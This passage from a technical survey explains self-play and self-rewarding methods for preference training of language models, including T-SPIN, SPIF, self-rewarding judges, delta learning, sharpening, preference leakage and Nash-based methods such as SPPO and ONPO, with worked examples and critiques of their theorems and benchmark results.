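The formula has no reference policy. Wang and colleagues replace the KL penalty in the opponent's objective with a reward for entropy, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. They wanted the training reward to match the log-probability that determines what the model writes. In nearly half of SPIN's second-round pairs, the dataset's answer had a higher implicit reward than the model's own answer but a lower log-probability. Under T-SPIN, the dataset's answers had a higher average log-probability in every round they measured. However,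 a model that imitated the dataset perfectly would give both kinds of answer the same average log-probability, because both would come from the same distribution.

Removing the reference policy also changes what exact training would produce. With τ = 1 and without the second term, the calculation behind Theorem 5.4 gives a policy proportional to p_data/π_t. In the running example, the model would go from 60/40 to 73/27 and then back to 60/40. A model that already matched the data would move to the uniform policy, which for a language model means random text. Including the second term at w = 0.1 hardly helps, since a model that had reached 80/20 after starting from 60/40 would still move to 53/47. T-SPIN's only theorem about its loss gives a formula for the gradient and doesn't guarantee convergence, so the method depends on stopping early even more than SPIN does.

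T-SPIN nevertheless worked well in the team's experiments. They again trained on 50,000 UltraChat examples for five rounds, with a slightly different set of ten tests. T-SPIN raised Zephyr-7B's average score from 38.56 to 43.47, while SPIN peaked at 41.14 and supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 examples reached 42.01. On Mistral-7B, T-SPIN ended at 45.02, compared with 44.17 for supervised fine-tuning and a peak of 42.60 for SPIN.

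Two tests account for most of the gain on Zephyr. The score on GSM8K rose from 25.85 to 40.67, and the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a minimum word count, rose from 2.76 to 31.08. Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr was made from, scored 23.63 on IFEval before any self-play, so much of that rise may come from recovering an ability that the earlier fine-tuning had suppressed. Starting from the same model as the Zephyr runs, SPACE reached a similar score on GSM8K (41.93) but only 16.82 on IFEval.

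The extra answers seem to matter. Without the second term, the Zephyr average dipped in the second round and ended at 41.79. A version with three answers and a reference policy also did worse than T-SPIN in every round.

### Self-play as imitation learning

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects these methods to the older field of imitation learning, in which a system learns from examples of expert behaviour without being told a reward. The simplest approach copies the examples directly, as supervised fine-tuning does. Adversarial imitation instead learns a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to do well on it. SPIN fits this description, with the dataset as the expert and τ log(π/π_t) as the reward.

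For SPIN with the logistic loss, Li and colleagues prove that each exact round satisfies

KL(p_data ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − 1/τ) KL(p_data ‖ π_t)

whenever τ is at least 1. In the running example at τ = 2, the bound promises that the divergence will at least halve, and it actually falls from 0.092 to 0.021. The factor is the same one that governs the log-ratio error, which also shrinks for τ between 1/2 and 1, where this proof doesn't apply. Neither result covers the τ = 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used.

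Their more general result, Theorem 4.4, bounds how far the two players are from equilibrium after K rounds. If rewards lie between −R and R, the gap is at most of order R²/√K, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The theorem covers a linear loss, but SPIN uses a logistic one. It also applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas developers use the policy from the last round. Finally, it assumes that the models can represent the expert's policy and the true reward.

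SPIN's reward has no upper limit, so R could be very large. Li and colleagues therefore propose SPIF, which adds a penalty on squared rewards. The best reward then becomes

(1/c) (p_data − π_t)/(p_data + π_t)

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In practice, SPIF uses a squared loss that pulls τ log(π/π_t) towards 1/c for the dataset's answers and towards −1/c for the model's. A wrongly labelled answer can then do only limited damage, because the loss stops pushing once the answer reaches its target. A further term penalises large changes in log-probability within a round.

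With the chosen settings, τ = 0.001 and c = 2, the loss without this last term would have its optimum at a log-ratio of 500 on a dataset answer, which many answers could not reach even if the model gave them every time. The term brings the optimum down to about 1. But removing it lowered Qwen3-4B's average score by only about 0.6 points after three rounds. As with SPIN, the length of training and the learning rate seem to determine how far the model moves.

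Li and colleagues compared the methods on three models with 50,000 UltraChat examples and five random seeds. The table shows scores after three rounds of self-play, averaged over their four main tests, which cover science, general knowledge and common sense.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
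| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIN did about as well as ordinary supervised fine-tuning here, a much weaker result than in the original experiment. One difference is that Chen and colleagues started from a model that had already been fine-tuned on the same collection. On GSM8K, SPIN slightly outperformed supervised fine-tuning, scoring 86.3% against 85.7% with Qwen3-4B and 39.1% against 36.9% with Mistral-7B. SPIF scored highest with both models, at 88.6% and 40.4%.

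The training records also suggest a second way that SPIN's signal can fade. In the first round on Qwen3-4B, the size of its gradient fell from about 10^4 to about 10^(−4). The model had learned to separate nearly all of its training pairs by a wide margin, so the logistic loss produced almost no gradient. Indistinguishable answers can't explain the drop, because a pair with a margin of zero still has half the maximum weight. SPIF's gradient stayed between about 10 and 100.

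SPIF still levelled off when Li and colleagues ran it for six rounds on Qwen3-4B. The average score rose in the first three rounds and then barely changed. They attribute this to the ceiling on any imitation method, although a model can also stop improving before it matches its data.

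## Ranking a model's own answers without human labels

SPIN needs a supplied answer to every prompt. A developer who has only prompts can have the model write several answers to each one, but then needs a way to choose which answer to favour. A reward model, another language model or the model in training can score the answers, and training then favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Alternatively, the developer can skip the scoring by producing two answers in different ways, so that one is likely to be better.

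### A model that scores its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as its own judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of judging, each containing an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. A language model wrote the justifications and scores, and the team kept them only if the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

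Each round of self-rewarding then has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and the team averages the scores.
4. DPO, with τ = 0.1, trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The team drops any prompt on which the two scores are equal.

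The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. Judging accuracy in the table is the share of pairs that the model ranked the same way people did.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | MT-Bench | Judging accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | not given | 6.85 | 65.1% | not given |
| Fine-tuned on answers and judging | 9.9% | 6.78 | 78.7% | 1,092 |
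| After one round | 15.4% | 7.01 | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 7.25 | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Answers more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the gain because automated judges tend to score longer answers higher. However, the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves in a small blind test, and their overall preference matched GPT-4's. The method didn't help with mathematics or logical reasoning, and the score on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 over the two rounds.

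The judge improved along with the answers, but by only 3 points over two rounds, compared with 13.6 points from the judging examples that the team had filtered using human rankings. The wording of the scoring prompt mattered even more. With a prompt from earlier work, the model in the first row was 26.6% accurate, instead of 65.1%. The experiment used few human labels, but it also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when training should stop.

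Later variants focus on the judging. In meta-rewarding, as *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes it, the model also evaluates its own judgements. The process-based method scores individual steps of mathematical reasoning, because earlier self-rewarding methods had done poorly on mathematics. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the model's internal judges to agree with one another. CREAM weights its training by how much models from different rounds agree on the ranking. Checking for agreement can remove random errors, but it can't detect a mistake that every version of the judge makes.

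The judge can also be much weaker than the model it trains. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained judges with 0.5 billion parameters or fewer on 30% of a dataset's human labels, and used them to label the rest for larger models. Each pair's weight in the loss is 2σ(Δ) − 1, where Δ is the gap between the judge's two scores. A gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76 and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10, so pairs the judge scores almost equally have little effect. The larger models did better with these labels than with human ones, even when people had labelled only 20% of the data. However, Afzali and colleagues ran each setting once and used a reward model to decide which answers were better.

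### Fixing the order with contrasting prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) has a model answer the same request under two prompts. The positive prompt encourages it to follow a principle, such as being harmless, and the negative prompt encourages it to break that principle. RLCD automatically labels the answer to the positive prompt as the preferred one. These pairs train a preference model, which then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

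Two answers sampled from the same prompt are often so alike that a judge choosing between them is close to guessing. RLCD uses contrasting prompts to make the answers differ more, which should make the labels more accurate. Yang and colleagues found that RLCD beat both a method in which a model judges similar answers and context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though it had seen a helpful prompt. The result held for harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters generating the pairs.

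Under Pukdee and colleagues' result for winners and losers drawn from separate distributions, an answer that appears 6% of the time with the winners' prompt and 2% with the losers' prompt has a score of log 3, or about 1.1. A factual error that is equally common with both prompts has a score of zero, so training on these pairs does not discourage it.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the positive prompt doesn't always produce the better answer, because a model may misunderstand the instructions and sampling is random. Its method, DLMA, uses a contrasting pair of prompts to generate the answers and again to score them, then trains with DPO.

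### Pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model

Developers can also change the model that writes the answer instead of changing the prompt. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the winner in such a pair can be no better than what the model in training already writes. Imitating that winner would not help the model and might even harm it, but the difference in quality between winner and loser, the delta, can still improve the model beyond the winner's level.

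The first test of this used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. The pairs showed that more headings were better, but not how many to write. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged.

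In a more realistic test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers alone lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but none of the preferred answers in the data were better than what the model could already produce.

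The main experiment started from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model. Its developers had built their preference data by having GPT-4o rate answers from strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but didn't have any answers rated. They took every winner from one small model and every loser from the next smaller model in the same family. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

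| Training pairs | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | several models | 63.0 |

The cheap pairs did as well as the expensive ones. But the model that wrote the preferred answers, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, was weaker than the starting model only on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 to the starting model's 31.2, so some of the improvement there could come from simply learning from a better model. The instruction-following test IFEval gives cleaner evidence, because both Qwen models scored below the starting model. They scored 64.0 and 44.2, and training on their answers raised the starting model from 71.3 to 78.6.

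To find out what makes a good pair, Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 combinations of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap in quality widened, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's 1-to-5 scale, and then levelled off. The winner's quality mattered little once it matched the starting model's. Two combinations made the model worse, both of which trained it to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers, in one case to the 32-billion-parameter model's and in the other to the 14-billion-parameter model's. Both the winning and losing answers became less likely during training, as in the displacement described earlier. They suggest that this does more harm when even the losing answer is much better than what the model writes, because training then suppresses good answers.

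Model size was a fair substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based order 80.5% of the time, and relabelling the best dataset with GPT-4o's preferences gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 without relabelling.

The Olmo 3 recipe mentioned earlier uses a 32-billion-parameter model's answers as winners and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answers as losers. This makes the gap between them very wide, but it also makes the winners strong, so the recipe's success wouldn't show that weak winners are enough.

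### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove their claim for a simple classifier. Each input is a random vector with d features, and its correct label depends on which side of a boundary it falls. A model is a direction in the same space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one, which is perpendicular to the boundary. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%. Training makes a student more likely to give a stronger teacher's label and less likely to give a weaker teacher's. When the two teachers agree, these effects cancel.

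On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions. The stronger teacher lies closer to the true direction, so this difference always has a component pointing that way, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. With α_c, α_r and α₀ for the cosines of the angles of the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student, training helps if

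(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × (overlap between the student's error and the difference in the teachers' errors)

Random errors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs meet the condition once there are more than 2,000 features.

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny. In this example, if the errors of all three models are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.2%. Training for much longer lowers it towards 57%, below both teachers. The student can reach 87% if the teachers make the same kind of error and the weaker one makes more of it, because most of the error then cancels in the difference between them. This might be one reason pairing models from the same family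 works so well, though a linear classifier is very different from a language model.

### Where improvement can come from

Delta learning uses outside information, because other models write the answers and the developers know which model is stronger. A model that writes and judges all the answers itself gets no such information, and processing its own outputs cannot create information it lacks. It is therefore reasonable to ask why self-rewarding should help.

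In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can often recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. Training can use this ability to improve the answers the model produces, a process they call sharpening. Swamy and colleagues relied on the same asymmetry to explain why RLHF can beat DPO.

In the simplest version, an answer's reward is its log-probability under the starting model, so no judging prompt is needed. Suppose a model begins its answer with token A 60% of the time and B 40%. After A it chooses evenly between two endings, and after B it always gives the same one. The most likely complete answer starts with B and has a probability of 40%, compared with 30% for each of the others. But a model that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A and misses this answer. Finding the most likely answer can be computationally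 intractable, even though calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

With this reward, the best policy under the usual KL penalty is

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + 1/τ)

In the example, it gives the answer starting with B 47% of the time at τ = 1 and 92% at τ = 0.1. Once an answer's probability exceeds one half, picking the most likely token at each step always finds it.

Sharpening depends on how often the starting model gives its most likely answer, y\*. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coefficient, the average of 1/π_ref(y\*|x) over prompts. If the model gives y\* once in 1,000 samples on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the starting model and evaluates the samples needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Deliberate exploration can avoid this limit in some cases.

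They tested the idea on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 answers for each prompt and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. This often beat picking the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuning the model on the selected answers gave it some of the same improvement. On mathematics problems, correct answers from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, tended to have higher log-probabilities than its incorrect ones.

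The method works only when higher rewards go to better answers. If a model's most likely answer is a common misconception, sharpening makes it repeat the misconception more often. A more elaborate judge can detect more, but if it can't distinguish a sound proof from a flawed one, training on its scores won't favour sound proofs.

### What repeated sharpening guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study training in which each round's model supplies both the reward and the reference policy for the next round. With exact training, each round multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by 1 + 1/τ. At τ = 1, a model that starts with a 51/49 split between two answers gives the more likely answer 99.4% of the time after seven rounds, whether or not that answer is correct.

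Their main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model is unsure of its own top answer, meaning that it gives that answer with probability 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n pairs each, the share is at most of order

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the starting model's value of Huang and colleagues' coefficient, γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the next most likely answer, and c is the lowest probability that any model in the process gives its own top answer. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

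The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the term that shrinks with more rounds is never larger than the first term, which remains. More rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. If a model has very low confidence on some prompts, c is small and the first term stays large no matter how long training continues. The theorem is also about confidence, and a model can become fully confident in wrong answers.

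### Errors that grow from round to round

When the same network writes and judges answers, an update that changes its answers also changes its verdicts. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both the answers and the verdicts using GPT-5 as the standard. On safety prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on its own answers initially matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Over three rounds of self-rewarding, the quality of its answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%.

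The team then flipped some of the model's correct verdicts. Flipping 5% of them reduced the gain from 2.3 points to 0.3, and flipping 15% turned it into a loss of 13.3. Nearly all the damage after the first update came from the judge getting worse. With 15% flipped, quality fell by a further 12.8 points after that update when the judge kept changing, but by only 0.1 in a control run that had the same first update and then kept the judge fixed.

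Self-rewarding can lower a model's answer quality even when no errors are added. Llama-3.2-3B started with an agreement rate of 71.8%, and three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding lowered its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. When Zhu and colleagues weakened the part of each update that would most affect the model's verdicts, quality ended at 84.4%, still slightly lower than before training. Agreement at the start seems to matter a great deal, but the level needed depends on the model and the task.

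### When the best and worst answers become alike

Sharpening also makes a model's answers to a prompt more alike, which makes them harder for the judge to rank. Suppose the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores add random noise of the same size. Among four answers, the highest and lowest scores differ by 2.9 on average, and the true qualities of those two answers differ by 1.5. If training then reduces the standard deviation of quality to 0.25, the scores still differ by 2.1, but the true qualities differ by only 0.12. Judging by the scores, the pairs look almost as informative as before, but their order is now close to random.

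Geng and colleagues found that a smaller gap in quality between the paired answers generally brought a smaller gain, which suggests that pairs of similar quality would teach the model little. Averaging several of the judge's scores helps if its errors are independent, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. One variant, temporal self-rewarding, takes the winner and the loser from different stages of training to maintain a gap in quality between them.

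### Judges that favour related models

Language models used as judges tend to score their own answers too highly, a bias known as self-preference. In self-rewarding, the model compares only its own answers, but the bias can still favour those most typical of its style, and training then makes that style more common.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, show that the bias extends to other models trained on the judge's answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained models on the three sets of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting students against one another. For each student in a pair, the leakage score compares its win rate w₁ from the judge whose answers it learned from with its win rate w₂ from the other judge:

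(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

The pair's score is the average of its two students' scores. A student that wins 60% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 30% when the other teacher is the judge scores 33%, although the two win rates differ by 30 percentage points.

| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
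| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

The effect is large in every comparison that involves Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. Those two judges may have similar preferences, in which case neither would favour its own student over the other's. Li and colleagues also found more leakage in the smallest students and in students whose training data included a larger share of the judge's answers. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 3% to 9% when the judge and the teacher are different models from the same family.

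Leakage makes it harder to tell how well training on a model's verdicts works, because the same model often provides both the verdicts and the final evaluation. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o rated the training answers, supplied some of them and judged the results. Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. When Llama 3.1 70B was the annotator instead, the gain was 62% as large. GPT-4o may be a better annotator, or part of the difference may come from its preference for answers that resemble its own.

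## Treating preference as a game the model plays against itself

Scoring answers one at a time always ranks them, but comparing them in pairs may not. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in the earlier three-way split of judges, no set of scores can match these preferences. Methods based on game theory avoid scores and look for a policy that no other policy beats, usually by having the model compete with itself.

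### How often preferences form cycles

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) imagine such a cycle among users who ask a chatbot how to spend a Sunday and choose between going outdoors, reading and watching television. They also cite research from 1954 and 1969 as evidence that human choices are not always transitive. Developers still need to know how often cycles happen among answers to ordinary prompts.

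If many judges each rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle about 9% of the time. This is a rough baseline, and real judges should usually produce fewer cycles because they share some standards. In the HelpSteer simulations described earlier, fewer than 2% of the preference tables were cyclic, and the random choice of attribute helped to create those cycles.

Counting cycles in raw verdicts would give a much higher figure. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a different judge decides each pair. The three verdicts then form a cycle 13% of the time, although the population's preferences contain no cycle. If the three answers are equally good, the verdicts form a cycle 25% of the time. Counting cycles in verdicts from human or AI judges therefore means little unless the count allows for the cycles that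 noise alone would produce.

Ratings of single answers, like those in UltraFeedback, rule out cycles, but a judge that compares two answers directly can produce them. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains larger models using one such judge, PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. PairRM outputs a number for each pair, and its numbers for A against B and B against C need not add up to its number for A against C. This makes cycles possible, though not necessarily common.

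### The preference game

In this game, two players each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a judge from the population picks the better answer. Each player wants to win as often as possible. A Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any policy the other player might choose. In 2023, Munos and colleagues became the first to treat alignment as this kind of game, according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*.

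In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock loses to one who always chooses paper, and any other fixed choice can be beaten in the same way. Choosing each option at random a third of the time guarantees an even result, on average, against every opponent. Similarly, if answer A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin, a policy should give each answer a third of the time.

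The shares are unequal when some majorities are larger than others. In an example from Liu and colleagues, B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. Each answer's share is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two exceeds 50%. The Nash policy therefore outputs A about 36% of the time, B 27% and C 36%, and each answer wins exactly half of its comparisons against this mixture.

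Mixing is necessary only when no answer beats all the others. An answer that beats all the others also beats every mixture of them, so the Nash policy always gives it. In the earlier example where A is the Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always gives A, whereas IPO favours B when the data contain all three answers equally often.

### One update for both players

The two players face the same problem. If they start from the same policy and follow the same rule, they stay identical, so one model can play both sides, which saves the memory a second model would need. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) credit this simplification to Swamy and colleagues, among others, in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*.

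To improve the current model π_t, treat an answer's win rate against it, p(y ≻ π_t), as the reward, and use π_t as the reference policy. RLHF's solution then gives the next model:

π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y) exp(p(y ≻ π_t)/τ) / Z_t

The update raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its win rate against the model's own answers. Suppose the current model gives answers A, B and C from Liu and colleagues' example equally often. The answers' win rates are then 47%, 50% and 53%. With τ = 0.1, the updated model gives A 23% of the time, B 32% and C 45%. A's win rate then rises to 51%, because A usually beats C and the model now gives C more often.

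As in RLHF, Z_t is a sum over every possible answer. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), Wu and colleagues' method, replaces log Z_t with 1/(2τ). It samples answers from the current model, estimates their win rates and minimises the average of

(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − (p(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)/τ)²

An answer should become more likely if it wins more than half of its comparisons and less likely if it wins fewer. Each answer has its own target, so lowering a winner's probability raises its term in the loss, whereas DPO's loss can decrease even when the winner's probability falls.

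Replacing log Z_t with a constant works well only if differences in win rate are small compared with τ. Wu and colleagues used τ = 0.001. Suppose that half of the model's answers win 60% of the time and the other half win 40%. The exact update would double the probability of the better answers and virtually eliminate the rest. SPPO's targets would make each of the better answers e^100 times as likely, which is impossible because together they already have half the probability. As with SPIN, the learning rate and the length of training must do much to limit the change.

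Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues (2024), removes Z_t by comparing two answers. With π_t as the reference policy, the exact update satisfies

τ h(y, y′) = p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y′ ≻ π_t)

DNO turns this difference in win rates into a target probability, q = σ(p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y′ ≻ π_t)), and minimises a contrastive loss:

−q log σ(τh) − (1 − q) log σ(−τh)

The loss is lowest when τh equals the difference in win rates. That difference is at most 1, so q is never above 73%. Estimating the win rates takes a lot of computation, so the practical version of DNO sets q to 100% for pairs with a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues point out that this version is DPO repeated on fresh answers. Setting q to 100% also removes the limit on the margin, since the loss keeps falling as τh grows.

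Online IPO reaches a related game by another route. Calandriello and colleagues (2024) draw both answers from the current policy but keep the original reference policy. If training settles on a policy π, IPO's solution implies that

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z

So π is the best reply to itself when each player's objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which makes π the Nash policy of this regularised game. Online IPO finds this policy if it converges.

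### SPPO's results

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, split equally across three rounds. The current model wrote five answers to each prompt, PairRM compared them, and training used the best and the worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 17.1%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average length after round 3 (characters) |
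|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| Repeated DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Repeated IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |

The final score, 28.53%, is impressive for a method that used such a small judge and trained without answers or verdicts from GPT-4. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the score from 22.9% to 38.8%. But SPPO's lead over DPO depends on which DPO run it is compared with. The company Snorkel had already trained the same Mistral model with three rounds of DPO and the same judge, and its model scored 26.4%.

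Accurate win rates don't seem to explain the gain. When Wu and colleagues estimated the rates from only the best and worst answers instead of all five, SPPO still scored 28.3%. Giving each answer its own target may matter more than solving the game. PairRM ranked the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to PairRM's bias towards long answers.

### The average of all rounds and the last model

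SPPO's average policy provably approaches a Nash policy. If τ grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, the remaining gap shrinks as 1/√T. To deploy the average policy, a developer would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each prompt. The proof doesn't cover the last model, which is normally the only one developers deploy.

The last model can get worse while the average over all rounds improves. SPPO's exact update is the same as repeated IPO with fresh answers and the current model as the reference policy. When preferences form a symmetrical cycle, this update never converges, however large τ is. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the Nash policy is an even mixture of the three. At τ = 1, a small deviation from this mixture grows by about 4% a round, and the policy circles the mixture about once every 22 rounds. The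 deviations largely cancel over a full circle, so the average stays close to the Nash policy. At τ = 10, the deviation still grows, but it takes about 1,700 rounds to double.

Liu and colleagues found the same behaviour in their three-answer example, where repeated DPO, repeated IPO and SPPO all moved away from the Nash policy. INPO, which penalises moving away from a fixed reference policy, did converge, but to the Nash policy of the regularised game. Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD, to find the same kind of policy.

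The policy that solves the regularised game can lose to another policy by a wide margin. Suppose that 60% of judges prefer response A to response B, but the reference policy produces A only 1% of the time. With regularisation strength τ = 0.1, the solution produces A 2.7% of the time, so a policy that always produces A beats it in about 60% of comparisons.

Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), Wang and colleagues' method, and COMAL both solve this problem by moving the reference policy. They solve the regularised game, use its solution as the next reference policy, and repeat. Each solution satisfies

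π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y) exp(p(y ≻ π_(t+1))/τ) / Z

This update differs from SPPO's only in using win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. For a symmetrical cycle in which each answer beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, SPPO's update multiplies the squared deviation from the Nash policy by 1 + a²/(3τ²). The new update divides it by the same number, so the policy spirals towards the Nash policy. The new update needs an inner loop of training because the win rates against the new policy are unknown until training has found that policy. In practice, both methods run the inner loop for a fixed number of steps and then replace the reference policy.

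COMAL's main theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give. Each of those answers would then have to win exactly half of its comparisons against that policy. This can't hold for language models, because they give almost any text some tiny probability, including strings of random words. Wang and colleagues' version seems safer, since it requires only that the starting policy give every answer some probability.

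Optimistic methods avoid the inner loop by forecasting the next win rates. In optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO), Zhang and colleagues replace p(y ≻ π_t) in the shared update with

2p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y ≻ π_(t−1))

If win rates change smoothly, the latest win rate plus its most recent change should be close to the win rate against the next policy, which MPO and COMAL use. With this estimate, the average policy approaches a Nash policy at a rate of 1/T instead of 1/√T. If there is only one Nash policy, the last policy also converges to it exponentially fast.

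The proof for the last model requires τ to be at least 8, far above the 0.005 to 0.015 that Zhang and colleagues used in training. For the symmetrical cycle, a similar stability calculation shows that exact ONPO updates converge only if τ is larger than a. At τ = 0.01, any majority above 51% would make them diverge.

The bound for the average policy, 4√D/T, is also very loose. Here D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, D is at least 1,082. The gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until about round 132. Zhang and colleagues describe three rounds as typical. Real training makes partial updates with a neural network, so these methods may work well for reasons the proofs don't cover.

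### When the judge is wrong or incomplete

Most of these proofs also assume that the preference probabilities are fixed and known. Nan and colleagues object that in practice each update determines which answers the judge compares next, so the comparisons can keep missing the parts of the game that would reveal the model's weaknesses. This is why INPO may need exponentially many comparisons when τ is small. One version of their exploration method keeps regret, the total shortfall over T rounds, to the order of log T, but it requires extra computational steps that the version they used on language models avoids.

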